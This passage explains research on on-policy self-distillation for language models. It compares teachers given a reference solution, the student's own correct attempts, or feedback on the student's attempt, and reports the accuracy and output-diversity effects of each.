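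The best evidence that showing the teacher a solution can help the student comes from Qiu and Agarwal's test of *Purified OPSD*, which discounts whatever the teacher could have predicted from the solution alone. They turned thinking on for both teacher and student. In that setting, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student and the loss is zero, so any gain must come from what the pipeline adds to the teacher's prompt. After 100 updates, the purified version raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while the standard method lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6. On an OLMo thinking model, the score was 55.8 percent before training, 58.5 with purified targets and 52.4 with standard ones.

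The teacher's extra information can also be a correct attempt by the student itself. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which such training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9 to 73.4 percent but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* attributes such losses to the sampling. The attempts shown to the teacher are mostly of the kind the model already produces most often, so training reinforces common solutions and makes rare ones rarer.

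Feedback about the student's own attempt may be more useful than either. In a method called SDPO, the student writes a program, the pipeline runs it, and the teacher scores the program again with the error message in its prompt. For mathematics, Robert and Qader describe a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher saw a copy of the student's attempt with only the wrong steps rewritten. Students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. The corrected copy changed the teacher's predictions only at the mistakes, whereas the reference solution changed them throughout the attempt.
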